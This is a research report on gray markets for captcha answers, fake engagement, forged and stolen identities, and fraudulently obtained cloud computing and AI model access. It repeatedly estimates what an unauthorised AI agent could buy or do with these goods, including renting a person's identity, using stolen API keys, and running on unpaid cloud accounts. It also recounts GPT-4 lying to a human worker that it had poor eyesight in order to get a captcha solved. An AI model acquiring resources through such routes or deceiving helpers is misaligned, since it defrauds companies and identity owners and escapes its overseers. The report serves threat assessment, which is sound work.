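Motoyama and colleagues recorded prices for captcha answers in 2010 and bought answers to test whether expensive sellers were better. They sent a captcha every five minutes to as many as eight services at once, for up to 133 days. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand answers. The $20 service had a median error rate of 11.3% and a median response time of 9.4 seconds. One $1 service had an error rate of 12.4% and took 9.6 seconds, and a $2 service had a lower error rate than either.

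The difference in price between captcha services had more to do with how the sellers found customers. Some had arrangements with the makers of spam software, which came with one service built in. Users of that software paid the higher price until another programmer wrote an add-on for a cheaper service.

Captcha-solving prices fell quickly before 2010. Workers could earn $10 per thousand captchas in 2007 and $1.50 by mid-2008. By 2010 a typical wage was 75 cents per thousand, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The fall seems to have stopped soon afterwards. *ThermoCAPTCHA* reports a stable price of $1 to $4 per thousand in 2026, but the product has changed somewhat because many websites now monitor visitors' behavior as well as setting a puzzle, and some AI models can solve the puzzles without hired workers.

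At $4 per thousand, one CAPTCHA answer costs 0.4 cents, a twentieth of the average price of a phone verification code for Facebook. Even if CAPTCHA answers were free, opening an account that requires both would cost almost as much.

Motoyama and colleagues also had to get past the sellers' checks. One service asked visitors to type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic, to keep Western customers out, and another phoned to confirm that the researchers had opened an account. The services generally took payment in advance, and two of the eight closed during the study, so a customer with money left in an account at either one could easily have lost it.

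### The NATO test purchases

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE) in Riga has run the longest series of test purchases. Since 2019, it has bought fake engagement and tracked what happened to it. Bay and Fredheim (2019) reported the first experiment in *Falling Behind*. It covered 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube (NATO StratCom COE, *Robotrolling*, 2020). Bay and Fredheim found that four in five of the fake engagements were still online four weeks after purchase. They also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of these were still active three weeks later.

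In the next experiment, in 2020, researchers paid three Russian companies €300 and received 337,768 fake likes, views and shares. AP's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators* reports that some went to posts by two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy. Grassley's office confirmed that he took part in the experiment.

Totals like this depend heavily on what the researchers order. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (2023), based on purchases from September and October 2022, reports that €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment was 450 times as expensive as a view, presumably because it needs an account and some text. Researchers who ordered mostly views would get a far larger total for the same money.

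The latest experiment, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran between September and November 2025, included many more comments. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and traced the engagement to 30,011 accounts. They put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. They give the same cost for a separate advertising test, whose listed parts add up to €251, so one of the two €252 figures may be a mistake.

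The table compares the platforms. The last column gives the cost per surviving account, calculated as before, with survival measured after five weeks.

| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Price of a plain account | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% | 1.3 cents | 7 cents |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% | 6.7 cents | 15 cents |
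| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 4% | 7.2 cents | 7.5 cents |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% | 71.5 cents | €17.90 |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% | 8.6 cents | 14 cents |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% | 0.8 cents | 1 cent |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% | 11.6 cents | 26 cents |

TikTok has two figures because the NATO report's text and its table of results disagree. The cost per surviving account is a rough estimate because the researchers tracked accounts that had been delivering fake likes and comments to paying customers, and nobody knows whether the accounts priced in the three markets would last as long. An account that posts quietly might last longer. About two months into the experiment, Bluesky removed all of the researchers' own accounts and X removed two of four.

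The price of an account can be a poor guide to the cost of one that survives. An X account costs about a fifth as much as a TikTok account, but by this rough estimate the two cost about the same once removals are included. VKontakte, a Russian social network, is the only platform where a surviving account would cost more than a euro. On the others, a thousand surviving accounts would cost between about €10 and €260. An unauthorised agent would need very little income to buy them, so money would not be the main obstacle.

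Removing an account does not necessarily remove the likes it has given. VKontakte deleted 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake engagement in place, and on Bluesky none of the engagement disappeared. Someone who buys likes may therefore keep most of them after the accounts are deleted, but an agent that needed the accounts to talk to people could no longer use them.

Enforcement appears to have improved. The average removal rate for fake accounts was 50.4% in 2025, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. This is a simple average of seven platforms' rates, so VKontakte and X raise it much higher, while TikTok's 4% lowers it. Between the 2024 and 2025 experiments, the share of engagement still online after four weeks fell from 62% to 43% on X, from 79% to 56% on YouTube and from 93% to 79% on Facebook.

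Part of this change may come from the sellers. The researchers used more sellers in 2025, and platforms can more easily find engagement from careless ones. A run of careless sellers would produce the same results as better platform defences. The comparison also covers only about a year, since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran the previous test in August and September 2024.

Delivery also slowed, with sellers delivering about 96% of the order within 72 hours in 2024 but only 76.5% in 2025. The NATO researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that platforms are detecting and removing the engagement. Sellers could also now be spreading out their likes to make them look natural.

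Account prices do not always reflect the strength of a platform's defences. Instagram resisted automatic registration more than TikTok and YouTube did, but its accounts were the cheapest of all. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that high prices are a sign of strong defences, which fits Facebook and Bluesky. Both suspended automatically registered accounts at once, and their accounts were fairly expensive.

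Five days after the researchers reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed only 2.5%. When the researchers showed TikTok some of the posts with fake activity, the company removed the activity from those posts but not from the others. TikTok can evidently recognise fake activity when someone reports it, but its routine checks had missed it.

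### What sellers earn

The latest NATO experiment includes evidence of actual payments, which price records lack. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, the government office that examines suspicious payments, tried to trace the cryptocurrency that the researchers paid to ten sellers. It could follow four payments all the way, but lost track of the other six in wallets where payment companies mix many customers' money.

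The four traceable wallets belonged to sellers of very different sizes. The largest seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, or roughly $10,000 a month, which would be the revenue of a small business in most countries. Another had received about $124,000 in 28 months, and the other two had received about $36,000 and $8,000. These are minimum figures, because a seller can use many wallets and accept several currencies.

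The Russian seller's wallet had very high income in 2024, which fell sharply after that year's elections. This fits the Cambridge finding about prices, and payments are better evidence of demand than prices. But this is only one wallet, and the seller may have moved its business to another.

### Likes and readers

Researchers were buying likes to study them before the NATO series began. For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues set up honeypots, Facebook pages made only to attract likes for study. They promoted some pages with Facebook's own adverts and others through like farms, which are businesses that sell likes. Some farms used bots and made little attempt to hide them, while others imitated the behaviour of ordinary users.

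The follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), describes 13 pages that the researchers began promoting in March 2014. They promoted five with adverts and eight through four like farms, and a program checked for new likes every two hours. The farms produced 4,453 likes and the adverts 1,769. The most expensive farm charged $70 per thousand for likes from anywhere in the world and $190 per thousand for American ones, which it advertised as "100% real likes".

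Likes have probably become cheaper since 2014, given that €10 bought 10,000 of them on average in 2022, but one 2014 seller and one 2022 average can't show how far the price fell. Prices varied widely even in 2014. *What They Do in Shadows* (2014), a study of 57 websites that sold Twitter followers, gives an example of 1,000 followers for $3. Followers and likes are different products on different platforms, though, and the expensive farm claimed to sell real people's likes.

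The description on the honeypot pages read "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." Facebook's adverts still brought in 1,769 likes, from accounts whose owners had either not read the description or ignored it. Likes from ordinary advertising are therefore weak evidence that anyone has read a page, and likes from a farm are even weaker evidence.

Fake followers are also poor evidence of who paid for them. In its first experiment, NATO StratCom COE found fake engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages, and estimated that more than 90% of purchases were commercial. In 2025 the fake accounts followed Indian politicians and reposted praise for China's military. But a customer can send followers to somebody else's account. *What They Do in Shadows* describes hoaxers who flooded a news site's Twitter account with fake followers in 2014 to damage its reputation.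 De Cristofaro and colleagues mention reports that farm accounts also like unrelated pages to avoid detection, and a popular politician's page would be an obvious choice.

None of these experiments measured influence. The NATO researchers bought engagement only for posts without political content, then counted how much arrived and how much remained. They did not measure whether the likes made a platform show the post to more real people, or whether those people changed their minds.

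The advertising test came closest to reaching a real audience. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran adverts through the ready-made advertising accounts they had bought and through an ordinary bought account on X. They spent €130 and got 206,234 views and 200 likes. The views presumably came mostly from real users, since the researchers bought no fake views for the adverts. An agent could therefore reach human readers for about 63 cents per thousand views, roughly six times the 2022 price of fake views (11 cents).

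The agent would still need an account that could advertise, and those cost more than ordinary accounts, especially on YouTube. The platform also has to approve each advert, and someone has to pay for it. The adverts got one like for every thousand views, so probably few viewers took much interest in them.

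## Criminal cases about forged, stolen and rented identities

A phone code costs a few cents, but getting past a serious identity check can cost thousands of dollars. Most of what is known about this trade comes from prosecutions and seized servers. Court papers and sales records are better evidence of prices than advertisements are, because they often show what customers actually paid. But they cover only the sellers that police caught, and prosecutors' announcements rarely mention failed attempts.

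### Forged document images

Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let new customers prove their identity by uploading a picture of a passport or driving licence, so a forger only has to produce an image. Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, sold such images from about 2021 to 2024 through a website called OnlyFake. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site offered driving licences from all fifty states, American passports and passports from about 56 other countries. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could order up to 1,000 documents at once.

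Cox (2026) reports a price of $15 per document in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. Nazarenko told Cox that a good forgery had taken him up to a week before he automated the work. His later customers included North Koreans applying for remote jobs under false names.

Prosecutors counted at least 10,000 documents, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds from the site. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000. Either the site sold far more than 10,000, or the cryptocurrency gained value after customers paid.

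Cox was the first journalist to report on OnlyFake, and Barrientos writes in *U.S. Arrests OnlyFake Operator Accused of Selling 10,000 AI-Generated Fake IDs* that the FBI's investigation followed that report. Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026 to an offence with a maximum sentence of 15 years. According to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, the judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough.

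VerifTools was a much larger site of the same kind. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*, the case began in August 2022, when the FBI was investigating people who used stolen identity details to get into cryptocurrency accounts. FBI agents bought fake New Mexico driving licences from the site as a test. Prices started at $9, and the FBI linked about $6.4 million in proceeds to the site.

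Dutch police seized the servers in August 2025 and spent months going through them. Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested* reports that police found 636,847 registered users and 915,655 documents generated in a little over two years, or about 33,000 a month. Users paid before downloading, so the count may include documents nobody bought. According to the sales records, which are more precise, customers paid about $1.47 million for 236,002 images of American documents, or $6.23 each. That is below the $9 minimum in the American announcement, perhaps because large orders earned a discount.

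The operators announced a relaunch the day after the seizure, according to The Hacker News (2025). Dutch police then pursued the site's customers. In April 2026 they arrested eight men and ordered nine other people, including two girls aged 15 and 16, to report to a police station. The girls' ages suggest that using the site took little skill.

Neither case produced a figure for how often the pictures worked. Prosecutors describe both products as a way around know-your-customer checks, and a Rotterdam police official said that criminals used the VerifTools images to evade "simpler methods of ID checks". At the average VerifTools price, each accepted image would cost about $62 if a company rejected nine out of ten, and over $600 if it rejected 99 out of 100. At the higher rejection rate, the buyer would probably attract attention long before the hundredth attempt.

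The Pioneer describes a smaller case in India in *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (2026). Delhi police paid a forgery site 100 rupees, about a dollar, and made a fake Aadhaar card, the national identity card, with invented details. The card's QR code held only what the officers had typed in and had no link to the official database. A company could have detected the forgery by checking the card against that database, however convincing the picture looked. The police found the site's operators partly through the phone number and payment account it used to collect money.

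### Stolen identities and laptop farms

North Korean software workers have obtained remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, even though sanctions bar them from working there. Employers interview applicants, report workers' wages to the tax authorities and post laptops to their homes, so the North Koreans use the identities of real Americans and pay people in the United States to run laptop farms. These are homes where a helper keeps employers' laptops switched on so that someone abroad can use them.

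The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a website where Oleksandr Didenko sold or rented the stolen identities of Americans to overseas workers, who used them to get hired on freelance platforms. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities, and his customers got jobs at 40 American companies. He also paid people in three states to host computers.

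CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts with freelance sites, money transfer companies, email providers and social networks, or about three for every identity he managed. His customers therefore got ready-made accounts along with a name. The money transfer accounts mattered most, because they let customers collect wages without opening an account at an American bank.

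The Justice Department seized Didenko's website in May 2024, Polish police arrested him, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison in February 2026. The announcement does not include a price for an identity, but laptop farm hosts' earnings give some idea of the cost of using one.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona for workers using 68 stolen identities. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman took in the laptops, forged signatures on pay cheques and received wages in her own bank accounts. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. She had labelled each one with the employer and stolen identity it was used for (Fortune, 2025). A judge sentenced her to eight and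 a half years in prison.

Chapman charged $176,850 for her help, or about $2,600 per identity. In another case, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four other helpers received nearly $700,000 for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, or up to about $8,700 per identity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes hundreds of employers' computers in the helpers' homes. The Wangs also set up shell companies with no employees, whose accounts received millions of dollars from the deceived employers. METR had predicted that shell companies would get AI agents past basic customer checks. The Wangs' companies passed such checks, but real people had opened the accounts.

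Unlike an invented identity, a stolen one has an owner who may notice and complain. Some of the Americans whose names Chapman's customers used ended up with tax debts on wages they had never earned. One could not get unemployment benefits because a North Korean worker was using the same Social Security number, according to Fortune (2025).

### People who lend their own names

Other helpers in these schemes sold the use of their own identities. Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names between 2019 and 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the applications got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The workers also opened bank accounts in the men's names. The department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide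 Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* records that Salazar and Travis, who was a serving soldier at the time, went to the drug tests themselves.

The court ordered Travis to forfeit $193,265, the amount North Koreans earned in his name, according to The Record. The three men's forfeitures add up to about $1.28 million, the total the employers paid in salaries, so the other two orders were probably calculated the same way. Each man's share can therefore be estimated, and the table compares these shares with those in the two laptop farm cases.

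| Helper | Identities used | Money the scheme earned | Paid to helpers | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 stolen | $17 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| The Wangs and four others | At least 80 stolen | $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 14% |
| Travis | His own | $193,265 | $51,397 | 27% |
| Salazar | His own | $409,876 | $4,500 | 1.1% |
| Phagnasay | His own | $681,926 | $3,450 | 0.5% |

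There doesn't seem to be a going rate for the use of someone's name. Going by the minimum payments that prosecutors established, Phagnasay received the least of the three men, although the use of his name earned the most. He may have done less of the work, or he may not have known what the use of his name was worth.

Minh Vong, of Maryland, let a man in China use his name to apply for a software job that required American citizenship. The application falsely claimed a degree and 16 years of experience. Vong attended the online interview himself in March 2023, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* records that he showed the company's chief executive his own driving licence and passport. The man in China then did the work.

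The company assigned Vong to a Federal Aviation Administration contract involving software that government agencies use to manage sensitive national defence information. At least 13 companies paid him more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

Vong's case is the hardest of these for an identity check to stop. The company correctly established who was on the call, so a better forgery detector would not have helped. The company needed to find out who was using the laptop four months later. Chapman's customers, who used stolen identities, also tried to get jobs at two government agencies and generally failed. Vong's partners reached government systems through a contractor, using the name of a real citizen who was willing to appear on camera.

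### Why a live face check is harder to pass

Because a document image is a file, a seller can prepare it in advance and sell thousands like it, and a customer whom one company rejects can try the same file at another. A live face check requires someone to be in front of a camera. Software compares the person's face with the portrait on the document and looks for signs that the camera is filming a living person, so a stolen licence is of little use to someone who doesn't look like its owner.

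The company can also keep the helper's face on file and may recognise it if it appears again under another name. This limits how many checks a helper can pass at one company, while a forger can put a new name on every document.

Software can now generate or alter a moving face, so a live check also has to establish that the video is real. No synthetic face appears in the announcements about the North Korean schemes, and where they describe how someone passed an in-person check, a real American turned up. But most of that hiring took place between 2019 and 2024, and face-generating software has improved a great deal since then, so the cases are weak evidence about how well a live face check works in late 2026. A generated face doesn't help with drug tests or fingerprinting, which require a person to be physically present. Dutch police have begun talks with companies that run identity checks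 about how to stop criminals getting around the checks.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

Forged images would probably be the easiest of these goods for an AI agent to buy, because OnlyFake and VerifTools both worked through a web form and took cryptocurrency. The agent with $32 a week to spare could have bought five VerifTools images a week at the average price. The images would help it only with companies that ask for a picture and nothing else.

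For stricter identity checks, the North Korean workers are the closest human comparison. They can do skilled work over the internet, but they can't legally take the job, open the bank account or live at the address where the laptop arrives, so they paid Americans to help. An agent with the same problem could try this too, and the rewards would be much larger than from publishing blog posts. Chapman's scheme brought in about $55,000 for each company it deceived.

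The price might not be a barrier either. The agent would need more than two years to save the $3,450 that Phagnasay received, but a helper might accept a share of future wages instead. The agent would still need to keep the job, and the employer would have many chances to notice something odd.

Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An agent would find it harder to establish trust because it has no personal ties of this kind. It would also depend on the helper's honesty, because wages arrive in an account that the helper controls or can reclaim by proving who they are.

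The helper would not have to know that the customer was software, and someone who rents out an identity has a reason not to ask many questions. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay never needed to meet the workers who used their names, and Chapman claimed not to have known that a sanctioned country was involved.

An early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 showed that a model might lie to a human helper about being an AI. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to get a captcha solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker provided the answer. Researchers had set up the task and operated the website for the model, so the test is not evidence that it could find and pay a helper on its own.

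Agents no longer need a researcher to reach such workers. On the platform that Qu and colleagues mention, AI agents can pay people for physical tasks without having to find someone willing to work for software. But a job such as collecting a parcel ends in an afternoon, while a person who opens a bank account for a stranger remains responsible for it and may go to prison, as most of these helpers did. An agent could conceal that risk from one worker, but it would need another worker each time a bank closed the account or the current one became suspicious.

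## How people have obtained cloud computing and AI access under false names

Cloud companies usually ask new customers for less information than employers ask of new hires. An email address, a phone number and a payment card are often enough to rent a small server, and the company checks more closely only when the customer wants a lot of hardware or stops paying. People have obtained computing without giving their real names by impersonating rich customers, opening free trials in bulk, renting from hosts that don't ask who they are, and using stolen access to AI models.

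An agent needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, only if it runs its own model. A model of about a terabyte would fill thirteen data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. These GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the agent would need to rent two servers, although one server of newer GPUs may be enough. Each GPU rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025, so the sixteen GPUs in two servers would cost $32 an hour. The agent in the earlier example has $32 a week to spare and could afford one hour a week.

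### False customers of large clouds

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, forged American driving licences for a dark-web forum in 2017, and the forum's owner gave him the personal details of 70 people in return. According to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022), Ho took over one man's American Express account and used the card to open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. Between November 2017 and January 2018 he obtained about $5.2 million of computing from AWS, and he got about $250,000 more from Google. He used the computing to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins.

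The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* describes how Ho talked the companies into giving him more computing power and letting him pay later. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users. The victim's financial staff paid some of the bills, and AWS kept supplying Ho after he failed to pay a $1.8 million bill. The Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) reports that AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails requesting payment failed. Ho also tried AWS under another man's name but got only $21 worth of service. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

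Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers, mostly through his own companies, using accounts under various names and company email addresses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed. Vumetric's *Crypto miner arrested for skipping on $3.5 million in cloud server bills* (2024) quotes the indictment, which alleges that Parks repeatedly asked for machines with GPUs and launched tens of thousands of them.

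Unpaid bills also exposed Parks, but suspending his accounts did not keep him out. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that he had five accounts at one provider and twice began using a new one within a day of a suspension for nonpayment and fraud. The authorities arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

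The two frauds worked in much the same way. A large cloud company typically bills customers after they have used the computing, and it limits how many powerful machines a new account can start. Ho and Parks both had to ask for higher limits, and the companies agreed because they believed false stories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) lists deferred billing among the privileges Parks obtained by deception. An AI model could probably invent a training company at least as well as Parks did, and it could keep answering emails about the bill for as long as they came.

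Neither man could have made a profit if he had paid for the computing. Parks mined about $970,000 worth of coins, or 28 cents for each dollar of computing. Ho mined about 1,470 ether and sold 203 of them for around 350,000 Singapore dollars. At that price, all of his ether would have been worth about US$1.8 million, or 34 cents per dollar of computing. Like them, an agent relying on unpaid computing would keep each account only until someone acted on the bill.

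At $32 an hour per copy, the computing Parks took was worth enough to run about 19 copies of a terabyte-sized model for eight months. Ho's AWS computing was worth enough to run more than 70 copies for three months. One copy can serve many agents at once, so either fraud could have supported hundreds of agents, but not the very large population that METR considered.

Both cases are several years old, and a similar fraud would probably be harder today, though it is hard to say how much harder. Ho's second attempt suggests that AWS may already have been checking more carefully by then. Demand for GPUs has also grown enormously, so providers now have more reason to ask why an unknown customer wants thousands of them.

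### Free trials in bulk

Some companies give software developers a little free computing, hoping they will become paying customers. In a campaign that researchers call PurpleUrchin, a South African group used software to open these free accounts and mined cryptocurrency with them. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by a security company's research arm, Unit 42, puts the number of accounts at more than 130,000, including 100,723 at the platform Heroku. During the campaign's peak in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five accounts a minute at GitHub, a site where programmers store and test code.

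Researchers uncovered the group in October 2022 by studying its software rather than its bills. Unit 42 traced its activity back to August 2019, more than three years earlier. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* mentions more than 130 program images on Docker Hub, an online library of packaged software. Unit 42 later collected over 250 gigabytes of the group's data. The first investigation found only about 3,000 accounts, a small fraction of the later total.

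Small losses per account probably helped the group last so long. Some accounts had unpaid balances, which Unit 42 took as a sign of fake or stolen cards, but one of the largest balances it found was only $190. According to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*, the security company Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost the platform $15 a month. A company is unlikely to investigate a $15 loss, and the total becomes visible only when someone links thousands of accounts to the same group.

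Free accounts like these could not run a large model. They typically provide a slow processor and no GPU, and thousands of small machines at different companies can't exchange data quickly enough to act as one large machine. An agent that pays for a model elsewhere could still use these accounts, but it would have to keep moving because trials run out.

Platforms responded to this kind of abuse by adding captchas or requiring a payment card. The Cloud Security Alliance describes another campaign in which attackers signed up for free online courses that included access to Google's cloud and its AI platform, then started dozens of machines for each fake account. The same article reports that people who abuse free trials automate the captchas and use websites that generate temporary email addresses, phone numbers and even payment cards. This is direct evidence that people can use the kinds of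 goods sold on gray markets to obtain computing.

### Bulletproof hosts and small GPU markets

Customers pay bulletproof hosts for servers because these companies ignore complaints. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025). It had rented servers to several ransomware groups, which lock up victims' files and demand payment. In February 2025 Australia had sanctioned another host and five people for providing the servers that held data stolen from millions of customers of the health insurer Medibank (Willkie, 2025).

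Investigators easily discovered that the St Petersburg company existed. Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider* reports that the company's general director advertised on criminal forums under an alias. A third host, under sanctions since July 2025, created a British company, which the US Treasury also sanctioned. Bulletproof hosting can last much longer than a fraudulent cloud account because the host already knows what kind of customers it has and doesn't want to remove them.

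These hosts probably have few GPUs. Ransomware groups mainly need web servers and storage, and export controls make advanced chips hard for a Russian company to buy. A bulletproof host would be more useful to an agent that needed only a small server. But many websites distrust network addresses they associate with crime, so the agent might find it harder to open accounts from there.

GPUs are easier to find on small rental markets, where individuals and data centres rent out spare machines by the hour. A customer can rent anything from one gaming card to a server with eight data-centre GPUs. A terabyte-sized model would need more than forty gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and these would be far too slow together if they were spread across forty homes. A single server of the newest GPUs would work much better.

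There is little good evidence about the use of false names on these markets. Many of them take payment in advance, so a customer who lies about their identity leaves no unpaid bill and gives the machine's owner no reason to complain. Advance payment also means an agent would need money before it could use these markets. The owner could also switch off the machine or copy whatever the agent had stored on it.

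### Stolen and resold access to AI models

Someone with stolen access can use a very large model without GPUs of their own. A program usually identifies itself to an AI company with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the company bills the key's owner. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that some thieves keep the access for themselves, while others sell it to people who have been banned by an AI company or live in sanctioned countries.

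In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over resold access to its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them (often at several price levels) and customers. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The company then named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, but it supports them with detailed evidence from its own systems.

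Microsoft noticed the scheme in late July 2024 because somebody was using customers' keys to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group had stolen keys from several customers. Microsoft did not know exactly how the keys were stolen. It also did not publish a date for the first theft, so it is unclear how long the scheme ran before July. Microsoft's lawyers received an email claiming that one of the group's relay servers had more than 3,500 users.

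Microsoft offered the service only to customers who met its eligibility criteria, but a stolen key gave its user the access Microsoft had approved for the owner. Microsoft also scans what customers send and receive for harmful content. Three of the users it later identified did not appear to have made anything prohibited, and Microsoft found them only after it began investigating the group. An agent using a stolen key for ordinary programming work would likewise give a content filter little to detect.

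The account's owner could still notice the theft from the size of the bill. Sysdig (2024) describes a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours of unauthorized use. An agent using $168 worth of MiniMax-M2.5 a week would take more than three years to spend that much. A large company might not notice the extra charge, but a student whose bill is usually $20 would.

Thieves have since built a more organised trade. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a chain in which one party looked for exposed AI systems, a second tested whether they worked, and a marketplace resold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers. The decoys recorded attempts, not sales, so they don't show how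 many people bought access or how long it lasted.

Stolen accounts can also provide ordinary computing on a large scale. The Record reports that Ukrainian police accused a man of hacking 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of a large e-commerce company, starting in 2021, and using more than a million virtual computers to mine cryptocurrency. A virtual computer can be a small share of a real one, so the figure is weak evidence about access to GPUs. Still, the case suggests that thieves can get more machines than Ho or Parks got by deception, without inventing a company.

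### Fraudulent accounts at an AI company

Customers can also get model access through accounts opened under false pretences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that manage large numbers of accounts.

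Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges used to copy Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed these exchanges with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. If each of 20,000 accounts had needed one American phone verification code at the average price of 26 cents, the codes would have cost $5,200.

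Anthropic has not published how long each campaign ran. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Similar behavior exposed the accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent requests with coordinated timing, and hundreds of them sent variations on the same prompts tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also matched technical details of the requests to public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

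TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it was published. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with them and argues in its post for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But other evidence supports its accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

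An unauthorised agent might find it easier to buy from such a reseller than to open accounts itself, because the reseller deals with the bans. The average fraudulent account in these campaigns handled fewer than 700 exchanges in total. An agent sending one request a minute would pass that number in half a day, so it might stand out more than those accounts did. But one agent doing varied work would not produce the repeated prompts that Anthropic found across hundreds of accounts. The reseller can read everything that passes through its servers and could alter the model's replies, so it has the same opportunity to rob the agent as any other dishonest seller.

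### Whether identity checks on computing customers would help

One proposed remedy is to make computing companies run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. Checking customers when they sign up could stop fraud that a company would otherwise discover only months later, when a bill went unpaid. These checks are more practical for GPUs than for phone codes because GPUs are expensive and relatively few companies own them in large numbers.

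The frauds described above suggest that checking customers' identities would work in some cases but not others. A live face check would probably have stopped Ho, who did not look like the man whose card he was using. Parks could have passed under his own name, but the provider could then have refused him when he came back the next day. Storm-2139 would have been unaffected, because the customers whose keys it stole had already passed Microsoft's checks.

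Whether an identity check deters someone depends largely on how much the account is worth to them. A free GitHub account cost the platform only $15 a month, so even a weak document check would probably have made PurpleUrchin unprofitable, because the group would have had to pay for forged images and some would have been rejected. Ho, however, got more than $5 million of computing with one identity. Someone expecting that much could easily pay Christina Chapman's rate of about $2,600 per identity for a real person's help.

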